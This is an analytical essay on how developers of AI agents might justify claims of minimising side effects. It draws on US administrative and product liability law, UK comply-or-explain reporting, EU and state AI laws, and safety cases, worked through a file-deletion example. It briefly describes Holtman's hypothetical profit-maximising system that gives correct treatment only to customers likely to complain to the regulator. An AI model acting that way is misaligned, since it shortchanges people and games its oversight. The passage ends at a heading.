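In many American states, someone injured by a badly designed product has to show that the manufacturer could have used a "reasonable alternative design". The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, adopted this test in 1997. Under it, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Someone whose files were deleted by an AI agent could, by analogy, point to a design that would have archived them instead, although courts don't always treat software as a product.

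These areas of law give the task of making the case to different people:

| Area of law | Who has to make the case | What happens if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| US air pollution, top-down method | The company, against the most effective control | The company must use that control |
| EU chemicals, when risks are not adequately controlled | The company, that no suitable alternative exists | The Commission refuses permission |
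| US environmental review | The agency, that it studied reasonable alternatives | A court may make it reconsider |
| US product liability, where this test applies | The injured person, that a better design was feasible | The manufacturer wins on that claim |

The third column matters most when evidence is missing. If nobody knows whether an alternative would work, the company loses under REACH, whereas the injured person loses in a product liability case. An agent's developer usually has the logs and can run the tests, so it makes sense for the developer to explain why it rejected a safer option.

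### Freeing space on a shared server

Suppose a user asks an agent to free 50 GB on a server that several people share. The agent considers six options. The last column shows the average number of files people would permanently lose under each option.

| Option | Frees 50 GB? | Cost | Files lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Do nothing | No | Not compared | Not compared |
| B. Delete the largest files | Yes | $0 | 4 |
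| C. Clear caches (temporary copies kept for speed) | No, only 35 GB | Not compared | Not compared |
| D. Move files to an archive | Yes | $5 | 0.2 |
| E. Ask every owner first | Yes | $150 | 0.05 |
| F. Compress files, then delete them without a backup | Yes | $10 | 4 |

An average of 0.2 means archiving loses one file for every five such jobs, perhaps because a copy is sometimes corrupted. Most of the $150 cost of asking is for the owners' time.

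The agent can rule out doing nothing and clearing caches because neither completes the task. Compressing the files before deleting them costs $10 more than only deleting them, and loses as many files. Only deleting them therefore dominates compressing them first, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The agent can reject compressing them first without knowing what a file is worth.

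The remaining options are deleting, archiving and asking. Each is better than the others in one respect, so the agent has to weigh the money an option costs against the files it loses. Let v be the average value of a lost file. An option's total cost is then the money it costs plus v times the number of files it loses.

Archiving beats deleting when

5 + 0.2v < 4v, so v > 5/3.8, or about $1.32.

Asking every owner beats archiving when

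150 + 0.05v < 5 + 0.2v, so v > 145/0.15, or about $967.

These are break-even values, at which two options are equally good. If the average file is worth anything between $1.32 and $967, archiving is the best of the three:

| Value of a file | Delete | Archive | Ask every owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $4.00 | $5.20 | $150.05 |
| $50 | $200.00 | $15.00 | $152.50 |
| $500 | $2,000.00 | $105.00 | $175.00 |
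| $1,000 | $4,000.00 | $205.00 | $200.00 |

The team would make the same decision whether an average file is worth $20 or $500. Deleting would be justified only if the files were nearly worthless, and asking everyone only if they were worth about $1,000 each or more. Even a gross disproportion test with a factor of 3 would only lower the upper threshold to about $322.

The top-down method reaches the same result in a different order. The agent first considers asking every owner, which loses the fewest files, and rejects that option if $967 is too much to pay for each extra file saved. It then accepts archiving, because $1.32 per file saved is clearly reasonable. The order matters if the agent knows nothing about the files, because it will ask the owners if it starts with the safest option but delete the files if it starts with the cheapest.

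### How the list of options can mislead

The agent chooses archiving only because it is on the list of alternatives. Without it, the agent would compare deleting with asking every owner, and would delete whenever a file was worth less than about $38. For files worth $20 each, the total cost is $80 for deleting, $151 for asking and $9 for archiving, so the careless option looks sensible if archiving is left out.

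A developer that wants to justify deletion could therefore pad the list with weak alternatives, such as compressing files and then deleting them. A reviewer should look for missing options instead of counting the ones listed. For example, the agent could clear the caches and archive only the remaining 15 GB. If clearing caches is free and loses no files, and the cost and risk of archiving are proportional to the amount moved, this option costs $1.50 and loses 0.06 files. It dominates archiving all 50 GB, even though clearing caches alone doesn't free enough space.

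People who don't work for the developer are more likely to notice such gaps, as the National Park Service did in Alaska. REACH invites outsiders to suggest alternatives. Smaller polluters in the United States may face less of this scrutiny, since EPA (2026) has proposed ending the minimum federal requirements for public participation in their permits and leaving the matter to state and local agencies.

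The description of a task can also rule out alternatives. If the developer defines it as "free 50 GB immediately at no cost", only deletion qualifies. Similar disputes arise under the Clean Air Act, where the EPA has long held that a company usually needn't redesign its project into a different kind of plant. *BACT analysis under the Clean Air Act's PCD program* argues that the analysis shouldn't be limited to the type of plant proposed, and points out that New Mexico and Illinois made companies planning coal-fired power plants consider turning the coal into gas first.

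The comparison means little if the company can define its project as narrowly as it likes, but if reviewers can replace a coal plant with a wind farm, the company is no longer choosing its own project. The same difficulty arises in the EU. The European Commission limited one use of the plating chemical chromium trioxide through "key functionalities and properties", then found no suitable alternatives for that use. Some of those properties may be essential to a safe product, while others may only describe what the existing chemical does well.

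For an agent, the user's purpose is a better guide than the developer's description. The user may want 50 GB because a program needs 30 GB and they guessed at the rest. Clearing the caches would then be enough, and asking the user one question could make all the riskier options unnecessary.

### Missing effects and uncertain estimates

The table of options includes money and lost files but leaves out privacy. If the whole company can open the archive, moving a salary spreadsheet there could do more harm than deleting it. Archiving also uses electricity and may come with a monthly fee. Once the developer adds these effects, deleting may be better than archiving in more than one respect, and a single break-even value may no longer be enough to choose between them.

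The effects that matter to other people are the easiest to leave out. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) describes a hypothetical automated customer-service system that maximises profit and learns to predict regulatory fines. It gives expensive but correct treatment only to customers likely to complain to the regulator. An agent that valued files by the complaints it expected would similarly take less care with the files of a colleague who rarely complains. It should value each file by what the owner would lose, whether or not the owner would complain.

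An average value can also hide a few important files. If 99 files are worth $1 each and one is a contract worth $50,000, the average is about $501 and the calculation favours archiving everything. If the agent can tell which file is the contract, it would be better to archive the other 99 and ask the contract's owner about it.

Estimates of risk may be wrong too. If archiving loses one file per job instead of 0.2, deleting is still best only when files are worth less than $1.67 each, but asking every owner is best above about $153 instead of $967. For files worth $50, archiving remains the best choice as long as it loses fewer than about 2.95 files per job, nearly 15 times the estimate. For files worth $500, it stops being the best choice at 0.34 files per job, so the developer would need a better estimate before relying on archiving.

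The developer can report such a margin without claiming to know the exact risk. But ranges help only if the original figures had some basis. An estimate of 0.2 based on 10,000 archived jobs deserves more trust than the same number generated without evidence while a model was writing its plan.

### Choices by the developer and choices by the agent

A developer decides once which tools the agent will have, and those tools determine its options. If the agent has no archive, it can only choose between deleting files and interrupting their owners. Blaming the agent for choosing badly between those two overlooks the developer's decision not to provide a better option.

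The developer can also justify spending that would make no sense for a single job. Over 1,000 server jobs, archiving loses an average of 200 files. Suppose that for $10,000 the developer could add software that checks each copy and prevents half of those losses. That is $100 per file saved, which may be worth paying. An agent considering a single job would rightly reject the software, because the $10,000 would save an average of only a tenth of a file.

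This comparison should come early, because every design becomes harder to change once people depend on it. In 1988 guidance quoted by the U.S. Supreme Court, the EPA warned that courts are less likely to impose stricter conditions on a plant as construction advances. A current EPA proposal would let companies build more of a plant's non-emitting parts before they have a permit, according to *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026), a notice from the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government. That could speed up construction, but a company that has already laid foundations for one design may find it easier to reject the others. Similarly, a developer that has already released an agent built around permanent deletion may be tempted to reject other designs.

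During each job, the agent needs to compare alternatives more quickly. Holtman describes a design in which software lists possible actions, removes the illegal ones, and scores the rest. The server agent could similarly list ways to free space, remove those that fail the task or exceed its permissions, and compare the cost and risk of the rest. Holtman suggests hand-written rules for the legal check, and they would also suit the permissions check. A language model can generate options that no programmer listed, but it can also omit obvious ones, so the developer should supply a short list of standard alternatives such as archiving.

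Holtman also observes that many engineers prefer to build a system to a specification and leave others to work out what the people affected by it want. Somebody still has to do this. An engineer can measure how often archiving corrupts a file, but the file's owners know better how much losing it would harm them.

A full comparison is unnecessary for a temporary file that the agent created a minute ago and no longer needs. For routine cases, the developer can set a default, such as letting the agent delete its own temporary files and archive other people's.

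The agent should depart from the default when the facts differ. For example, if all the large files belong to the user who made the request, the agent can ask one person instead of the whole team. The agent should then ask, because asking might cost $1 instead of $150, making it cheaper than archiving, and it also loses fewer files.

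## What a reasoned explanation must contain

A developer that has compared its options still has to convince people who weren't there that it chose well. In a reasoned explanation, the developer links the evidence to its choice and explains why it rejected the main alternatives.

American courts have had to decide what a reasoned explanation must contain, because Congress often gives federal agencies open-ended instructions, such as to set standards that meet "the need for motor vehicle safety". Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges check whether the agency had adequate reasons for its decision and gave them, not whether they would have made the same decision themselves.

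### The seatbelt case

In 1967 the US Department of Transportation required seatbelts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. The department then turned to passive restraints, which protect people without requiring them to do anything. The two kinds were airbags and automatic seatbelts, which stay attached to the door and close around the passenger. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the department, estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The department ordered manufacturers to install one or the other, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year.

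NHTSA had expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 manufacturers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99%, and most of these belts could easily be detached permanently. NHTSA decided that it could no longer expect much safety improvement and that the cost of about $1 billion was therefore unreasonable. It cancelled the whole requirement, and State Farm, an insurance company, and others challenged the decision.

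In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against NHTSA in an opinion by Justice White. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags in every car. This would have addressed the concern that people would detach their belts, and NHTSA still believed that airbags worked, yet its statement of reasons never mentioned the option. The Court didn't expect an agency to consider every conceivable device, but airbags were already one of the two ways to comply with the rule that NHTSA was cancelling.

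The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. The rule needed to raise belt use by 13 percentage points to justify its cost, and NHTSA said it couldn't reliably predict even a 5-point increase. Surveys of cars with automatic belts had found more than twice the usual rate of use, but NHTSA said the buyers were unusual and their cars wouldn't start with the belts undone. The majority left that judgement to the agency. But it held that NHTSA had overlooked an important difference. People have to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, works until someone detaches it again. Between 20% and 50% of motorists wore a belt occasionally, so the new belts might protect many of them much more often.

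NHTSA had also dismissed non-detachable automatic belts because it feared the public would hate them as much as the device that stopped cars from starting, which Congress had banned in 1974. The majority pointed out that these belts don't stop a car from working, so anger at that device was poor evidence of how people would react to the belts.

Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four justices who disagreed, thought NHTSA's explanation of the detachable belts was "by no means a model" but good enough. He added that a newly elected administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one. He was right that judges shouldn't use weak wording as an excuse to impose their own policy. But he agreed that NHTSA had to explain why it had ruled out airbags.

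### The test that follows

An adequate explanation, on this reasoning, has to do three things:

- address the factors that matter under the mandate, without leaving out an important part of the problem
- connect the facts to the choice, so that the evidence supports what the agency did
- give a reason for rejecting any obvious alternative

Suppose a developer finds that users approve every deletion without reading the confirmation message, so it removes the message and lets its agent delete files freely. The developer has good evidence that the message doesn't work, but that evidence doesn't justify leaving users unprotected. The agent could instead move files to a bin that empties after thirty days. If the developer can't explain why it rejected that option, it has made the same mistake as NHTSA.

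An agency can act when the evidence is uncertain, but Justice White wrote that it can't justify its decision merely by reciting the words "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it is abandoning a safety rule before looking for more evidence. Likewise, a developer can't justify dropping a safeguard just by saying that side effects are hard to measure.

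The explanation doesn't have to be elegant. Courts will uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if they can follow the agency's reasoning.

### Late reasons, changed positions and unanswered objections

In court, NHTSA's supporters argued that airbags might not suit small cars and that the public might object to them. The justices refused to consider these arguments because NHTSA had not relied on them when it made its decision.

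This principle comes from *SEC v. Chenery*, which reached the Supreme Court twice. The Securities and Exchange Commission had prevented a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation. In 1943 the Court set aside the Commission's order because the earlier court rulings it relied on didn't support it, and the Court would not supply a better reason. The Commission then reached the same result based on its own experience and the purposes of the statute, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

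If a developer writes a justification only after a customer complains about a missing folder, it may be sensible, but it is weak evidence of why the agent had permission to delete the folder. A dated record from before the release is much stronger evidence.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court reviewed a change of policy by the Federal Communications Commission, which had tolerated isolated swear words on television, then decided that even one could be indecent. The Court held, by five votes to four, that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and have good reasons for the new policy, but doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must give a more detailed justification if it now contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people have come to rely seriously on the old policy.

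A developer might require a person to approve an AI system's deletions, then drop the requirement a year later. If it introduced the requirement because 3% of deletions in a test were mistakes, it should explain whether that error rate has changed. It should also consider users who stopped making backups because they trusted the approval step.

The Court considered unanswered objections in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The EPA had rejected 23 states' plans for limiting ozone pollution that drifts into other states, and imposed a federal plan instead. According to ELR's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), a case summary, the EPA assumed that all the states would take part when it chose the most cost-effective pollution controls. But courts suspended its rejection of 12 of the states' plans. Those 12 states accounted for more than 70% of the emissions the EPA meant to address, according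 to Cooley PubCo (2024), a law firm's blog.

People had warned the EPA about this possibility before it issued the plan. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Ohio v. EPA* describes how the agency responded by adding a clause that kept the plan in force if states dropped out. But the clause didn't address the objection, which was that the same controls might no longer be cost-effective with fewer states. Justice Gorsuch allowed that there might be an answer, but wrote that "it does not appear in the final rule" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Ohio v. EPA*, 2024).

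The decision is weaker authority than *State Farm*. The Court voted five to four to suspend the plan while the case continued, so it decided only that the challengers were likely to win. Justice Barrett argued in dissent that the EPA's method didn't seem to depend on how many states took part. *The Supreme Court Pauses the Good Neighbor Plan*, an analysis from Harvard's environmental law programme, criticises the Court for deciding such matters without full briefing.

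Still, the EPA's mistake is easy to make. A tester might warn a developer that its agent's plan for moving files is safe only while the archive is working. If the developer replies that the agent will carry on when the archive fails, the developer hasn't explained whether that is safe.

### Whether private developers should owe the same explanation

These cases bind public agencies. An American court can't use the Administrative Procedure Act to cancel a company's product decision on the ground that the company explained it badly.

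There is a good case for expecting similar explanations from AI developers. Agencies have to give reasons because they use expert judgement under a vague mandate, and the people affected can't easily check it. In *State Farm*, the Court repeated an older warning that expertise without strict requirements could become "a monster which rules with no practical limits on its discretion". A developer that decides what "minimise side effects" means also has wide discretion. It holds the logs, and its agents can damage the files of people who never chose the product. Writing reasons down can also improve the decision. Someone at NHTSA who had to write a page about airbags might have noticed that the agency had no reason to reject them.

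On the other hand, an agency can force people to obey and its officials are mostly unelected, so the public has a special claim to their reasons, whereas a customer who dislikes one company's AI agent can usually switch to another. Detailed explanations may also expose trade secrets or help attackers find the checks an agent skips. Someone who lost files could use an explanation in court if it shows that the developer rejected a safer design because of the cost. The developer may therefore be tempted to write little, or to avoid looking for safer designs.

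Requiring explanations also risks paralysis. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that the courts' demands helped push NHTSA from writing safety rules towards recalling defective cars. A developer that has to justify every change might leave a bad default alone.

The argument about customers is weakest where side effects fall on outsiders, who can't switch. Secrecy is a reason to show some details only to an auditor. The difference in power is a strong argument against letting judges cancel product decisions, but a much weaker one against making developers record and disclose their reasons. Developers could reasonably adopt the courts' test without the courts' remedy, and apply the test in full only to choices that could do serious damage. The fear of lawsuits is harder to answer. Some protection for honest records might help, though it could also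 shield a developer that knowingly chose a dangerous design.

### Comply or explain

Britain has long asked private companies to give reasons. Its Corporate Governance Code contains broad principles and more specific provisions, such as that a chair should not stay for more than nine years. The Code is technically voluntary, but Mondaq's *Corporate Law Update* (2026) explains that commercial companies listed in the UK must either comply with it or explain how they have departed from it. Investors then judge the explanation.

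The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator responsible for the Code, describes a good explanation in *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026). The company should set out the background, give convincing reasons for its alternative, consider the risks and how it will reduce them, and state whether and when it intends to comply. The language should be clear and persuasive.

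The FRC's good example comes from Rolls-Royce. Under the Code, the chair of a committee on executive pay should have served on such a committee for at least 12 months. When the previous chair left, Rolls-Royce appointed a director who had formally joined the committee only five months earlier. It explained that she had attended six of the committee's meetings, had spent four years on the audit committee and had run human resources for a workforce of 55,000. A reader can check these facts and decide whether they make up for the missing months. In one of the FRC's weak examples, a company says only that its directors have determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively".

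### How good the explanations are

*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that they often gave standard explanations. The detailed figures come from an earlier version (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005). The researchers checked 1,286 annual reports against eight provisions, a total of 10,288 decisions to comply or not. Companies complied in 84.7% of cases, leaving 1,576 departures.

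In 17% of the departures, the company gave no explanation. For most provisions, the researchers found that roughly two in ten departures had no explanation, six had a general one and two had a specific one. They counted an explanation as specific if it included verifiable details about the company. BBA met this test in 1998 by explaining that it had delayed naming a senior independent director because three of its non-executive directors had joined within the past year. Reuters did not meet it in 1999 when it called such an appointment "unnecessary at present". The researchers didn't judge whether the specific reasons were good, so the share of departures with a good explanation may be lower than two in ten.

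Investors didn't seem to mind poor explanations. Companies tended to repeat the same one for years and then switch to full compliance. The supermarket company Morrison had no non-executive directors and explained little, but Arcot and colleagues report that shareholders apparently didn't object until its profits suffered after a takeover in 2004.

They also found that companies which complied, or gave specific explanations, returned about 5% a year more to investors than those with general explanations or none. The gap was over 12% after they adjusted for company size and the ratio of book value to market value. They take this to mean that poor explanations can reveal poor governance, and that the market was overlooking it. But they didn't adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, and the figures don't show that writing a better explanation makes a company perform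 better.

The FRC's recent reviews of 100 companies each suggest that the problem persists. The Accountant's *Strides made in corporate governance reporting but more work needed* reports that the 2023 review found many examples of boilerplate. The FRC (2025) found that companies were increasingly giving clear, specific explanations, but its *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (November 2026) described the quality of explanations as inconsistent and still in need of improvement.

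In that review, 39 companies had departed from at least one provision, up from 25 in 2025. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026) gives the 2024 figure as 28. The FRC cares more about the explanations than the number of departures, so it doesn't regard the increase as a failure. It also found that companies too often reported what their boards had discussed or decided without explaining what changed as a result. An AI developer would do the same if it announced that it had reviewed its agent's deletion policy but didn't say whether the agent now deletes fewer files by mistake.

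### Objections to requiring explanations

A developer can pick the cheapest option and make up its reasons later. *Chenery* prevents an agency from giving new reasons in court, but not from inventing reasons beforehand, and the Securities and Exchange Commission got the result it wanted on the second attempt. However, an auditor can check the facts in an explanation whatever the developer's motives were. If the developer claims that archiving loses one file in every five jobs, the auditor can count the lost files. Having to explain can also change the outcome. According to a US Department of Justice court filing, after *State Farm* the Secretary of Transportation adopted a standard requiring passive restraints in all new cars, phased in from September 1986.

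The British evidence better supports the complaint that explanations turn into boilerplate. Readers are partly to blame. The FRC (2026) warns that investors and their advisers have become suspicious of any departure from the Code, so companies declare full compliance even when another approach would be better. AI developers would be tempted to do the same if customers treated every admitted side effect as a scandal.

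A reader can test for boilerplate by asking whether a competitor could publish the same sentence. Someone also has to read the explanations and reject the empty ones. Where companies almost never have a good reason not to comply, a mandatory rule may work better. Arcot and colleagues found that for three of the eight provisions, including the one requiring non-executives to make up at least a third of the board, companies gave no explanation more often than a specific one. They suggest that little would be lost by making such provisions compulsory. Likewise, if no developer can give a good reason for letting an agent permanently delete customers' files without a backup, a ban would remove the need to review explanations for doing so.

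Small developers have the strongest complaint about cost. Suppose an explanation takes 40 hours of work at $100 an hour, or $4,000 in total. That is 0.04 cents a run for a developer whose agent runs ten million times a year, but $2 a run for one whose agent runs 2,000 times a year.

A small developer can keep the cost down by writing less when less is at stake and by reusing recognised good practice. The FRC found that the most effective reports weren't necessarily the longest, and that some smaller companies wrote concise and insightful ones. Its *Annual review recognises continued high standards of corporate reporting* (2026) reports that the gap in quality between larger listed companies and others is narrowing. But even a small listed company usually has lawyers and accountants, and a developer with two employees may have neither. A regulator could help by publishing worked examples for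 common tasks. It shouldn't excuse a small developer from explaining a serious risk, because losing a file is just as bad for its owner whatever the developer's size.

### What to include when claiming to have minimised side effects

A developer that claims to have minimised side effects should include seven items in its explanation. The last column gives examples of entries a reader should reject.

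| Item | What the developer should state | Inadequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reading adopted | How it interprets the standard, and whom it is trying to protect | "We take side effects seriously" |
| Baseline | The state of the world with which it compares the result | "Compared with normal operation" |
| Proxies | What it counted, and which important effects the count leaves out | "Impact was low" |
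| Options | The realistic alternatives, including doing nothing, and why it rejected each one | "There was no better option" |
| Stopping rule | The test it used to reject further precautions | "Further measures were impractical" |
| Uncertainty | Where its figures came from, and how wrong they could be before it would choose differently | "Estimates may vary" |
| Reopening | The events or results that would make it decide again | "We keep this under review" |

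The developer should date the explanation, answer any serious objections it has received, and acknowledge any change from its earlier policy. A developer can write one explanation for thousands of similar jobs, so the agent needs to record its reasons only when it departs from the usual choice. The developer could also use the explanation as evidence for one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

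The following sample covers the choice to archive files on the shared server. It assumes that owners value an average file at $50 and that the developer hasn't yet tested clearing caches and archiving together.

> The developer recorded this explanation before release. When a user asks for 50 GB of space, the agent will move files to the archive. The developer interprets "minimise side effects" as protecting owners from losing files they still want, so it counts how many files owners would permanently lose under each option, compared with leaving the server alone. This count doesn't cover privacy, so archived files keep their access restrictions. Archiving costs $5 and loses an average of 0.2 files per job, based on 10,000 earlier jobs. Doing nothing or only clearing caches would not free enough space. Deleting the largest files is free but loses four, and compressing them first costs $10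 and loses as many. Asking every owner loses only 0.05 files but costs $150. The developer adopts a safer option unless the extra cost is more than three times the value of the files it would save, so it would ask every owner only if an average file were worth at least $322. Owners estimate $50. At that value, archiving remains the right choice unless it loses more than about one file per job, five times the present estimate. Clearing the caches and archiving the remaining 15 GB might cost only $1.50 and lose 0.06 files, but could interrupt other people's programs. The developer will test this within a month, and will archive in the meantime because owners can retrieve nearly all archived files. It will reconsider when it has the test results, if losses exceed one file per job, or if owners raise their estimate above $322. If the agent finds a file that looks irreplaceable, such as a signed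 contract, it will ask the owner before moving it.

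## How duties to explain apply to AI developers and their systems

Hardly any law would require a developer to publish an explanation like the one for the shared server. The European Union and some American states require written reasons from AI developers, but mostly from the largest companies and about the most serious risks. An agent that loses two hundred files a year is far below the thresholds in these laws.

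A developer can still use a safety case, a method that regulators and AI companies have taken from older industries. The developer also needs a way to check the explanations an agent gives for its own actions, because these explanations can be wrong or incomplete.

### The EU code of practice and the alternatives to it

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 53 requires most of these providers to document their models and to tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. These providers must test the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

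A provider can rely on an approved code of practice to show that it complies. If it follows neither the code nor an official technical standard, Article 53(4) of the EU AI Act requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission then assesses. Article 55(2) sets the same requirement for models with systemic risk. This resembles comply or explain, except that a regulator judges the explanation and can fine the provider. The duties began on 2 August 2025, with the Commission's enforcement starting a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

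The Act doesn't define "adequate". A provider such as Meta, which declined to sign the code in 2025, must show that its own methods satisfy the Act but needn't copy the code's procedures. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) suggests a possible test. Its signatories recognise that a provider may use more efficient methods if it can demonstrate equal or better safety. HSE applies much the same test to British companies that depart from good practice.

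CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that signatories to the code face a lighter administrative burden than providers that prove compliance another way. But the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The code's safety and security chapter sets out when a signatory must give reasons:

1. Under Measure 1.1, the company writes a framework that describes and justifies its criteria for accepting a risk.
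2. Under Measure 4.1, it applies those criteria to a particular model.
3. Under Measure 4.2, it decides whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model.
4. Under Commitment 7, it reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The company must also record how and why it changes its framework, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It must reassess the framework at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests the risks are no longer acceptable.

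OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to satisfy the code. In it, the company commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. Recording those conditions is useful for any safety decision, because readers then know what evidence should reopen the decision.

None of this applies when an agent deletes a folder of one company's invoices. The code is meant to be interpreted in light of its stated purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Even on the most generous reading, losing those invoices isn't a systemic risk.

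### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to a passage quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The company must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days.

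A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing certain things, such as helping with weapons or escaping its developer's control.

Under SB 53, companies have to follow the frameworks they publish, so an explanation in one is also a commitment. TensorFeed, a website that covers AI, distinguishes OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, which goes beyond legal requirements, from the company's legally enforceable Frontier Governance Framework.

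Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The Frontier Governance Framework also requires OpenAI to sufficiently minimise excessive risks before deployment. In both documents, "sufficiently" implies a point at which OpenAI can stop reducing risk, but the word doesn't specify that point.

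New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. When a law relies on publication, a company can publish a confident account that nobody checks. Illinois's SB 315 addresses this weakness by providing for audits. However, an auditor who reads that OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" a risk still has to find out what OpenAI took that to mean.

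The GDPR, Europe's older data protection law, comes closer to covering ordinary side effects. Under Article 33, an organisation must usually report a personal data breach to the authorities within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Accidental destruction of personal data counts as a breach, so an agent that wipes the only copy of a clinic's patient records could trigger the duty to report. That duty generally falls on the clinic, which is responsible for the data, rather than on the agent's developer.

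| Duty | What needs explaining | Who receives the explanation | Reaches ordinary side effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | The model's design, abilities, limits and energy use | The authorities on request, and companies building on the model | Indirectly |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code | Why systemic risks are acceptable | The AI Office | No |
| SB 53 | How the company handles catastrophic risk | The public and the state | No |
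| RAISE Act | How the company handles severe risk | The public and the state | No |
| GDPR, Article 33 | What happened to the data, and the likely consequences | The data protection authority | Yes, if personal data are involved |

Article 9 of the AI Act can cover some side effects of high-risk systems. But a small company that builds a file-sorting agent on someone else's model will often have no statutory duty to explain the agent's side effects. Customers who want an explanation will have to ask for one in the contract.

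### How a safety case works

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace safety cases to industries such as energy and transport, which adopted them after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s. Companies had mostly shown safety by following design rules, which critics thought discouraged them from examining the whole system.

A safety case has four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. The argument connects the objective to the evidence, which includes test results, expert opinions and records from use. The developer normally writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides. All three parties start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

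In Buhl and colleagues' illustration, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million a year. The developer argues that its model isn't capable enough to cause such an event. It identifies the dangerous abilities the model would need, then offers tests showing that the model lacks them. Once the model improves by more than a stated allowance, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one.

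A reviewer can challenge each part of the case. The objective may ignore smaller disasters, the argument may overlook an ability that matters, and the tests may not have revealed everything the model can do. Safety engineers call a reason that would undermine a claim a "defeater", and a good case records the defeaters its authors considered and how they answered each one.

A safety case has to show that the outcome is good enough, which is more than a court requires when it reviews an agency. After *State Farm*, an agency has to show that it reasoned properly from the evidence, and its decision can survive even if the outcome is bad. Proof that the developer followed its own framework isn't enough for a safety case, which must also explain why following the framework makes the system safe.

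Buhl and colleagues report that critics think safety cases can create false confidence, because writing an adequate one and reviewing it are both very difficult. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

### A safety case for minimised side effects

Suppose the developer of the shared-server agent claims, "When this version of the agent frees space on a shared server, it keeps permanent file loss to a minimum." Suppose the developer has also run 300 test jobs with signed contracts hidden among the files. To support the claim, the developer needs at least four smaller ones.

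| Supporting claim | Evidence | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| A. Permanent loss is the side effect that matters most | Interviews with file owners | Owners may care as much about who can open the archive |
| B. Archiving loses 0.2 files per job | Logs of 10,000 earlier jobs | A new customer's archive may be less reliable |
| C. The agent archives as planned and asks about contracts | No failures in the 300 test jobs | The true failure rate could still be about 1%, and a model update could raise it |
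| D. No other option loses fewer files at a reasonable cost | The comparison of six options | The developer hasn't tested clearing caches and archiving the rest |

D is the weakest claim. More logs would strengthen B and more tests would strengthen C, but D covers every feasible option, including those nobody has thought of. Clearing the caches first and archiving only the rest is already a strong alternative. Until the developer tests it, the evidence supports only the claim that archiving is the best option tested so far.

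A fixed threshold like the one in Buhl and colleagues' illustration would avoid this problem, because the developer could meet it without knowing whether a safer design exists.

A simple calculation shows where extra work would help most. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of A, B and C but only 60% confident in D, and treats the four as independent. The overall confidence is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 0.51

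Raising the first three to 99% would increase the total to only 0.58, while raising D to 90% would increase it to 0.77. These numbers are rough because real claims are rarely independent, but a developer that spends its whole budget on more test jobs would clearly be working on the wrong part.

The developer can make D provable by narrowing it. For example, it could claim that its engineers, two customers' administrators and an outside reviewer searched for alternatives and found none that both lost fewer files and passed the stopping rule. A reader can check who searched, where they looked and what they rejected. This claim is weaker than saying no better option exists, but it's an honest use of "minimised".

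### Safety cases in 2026

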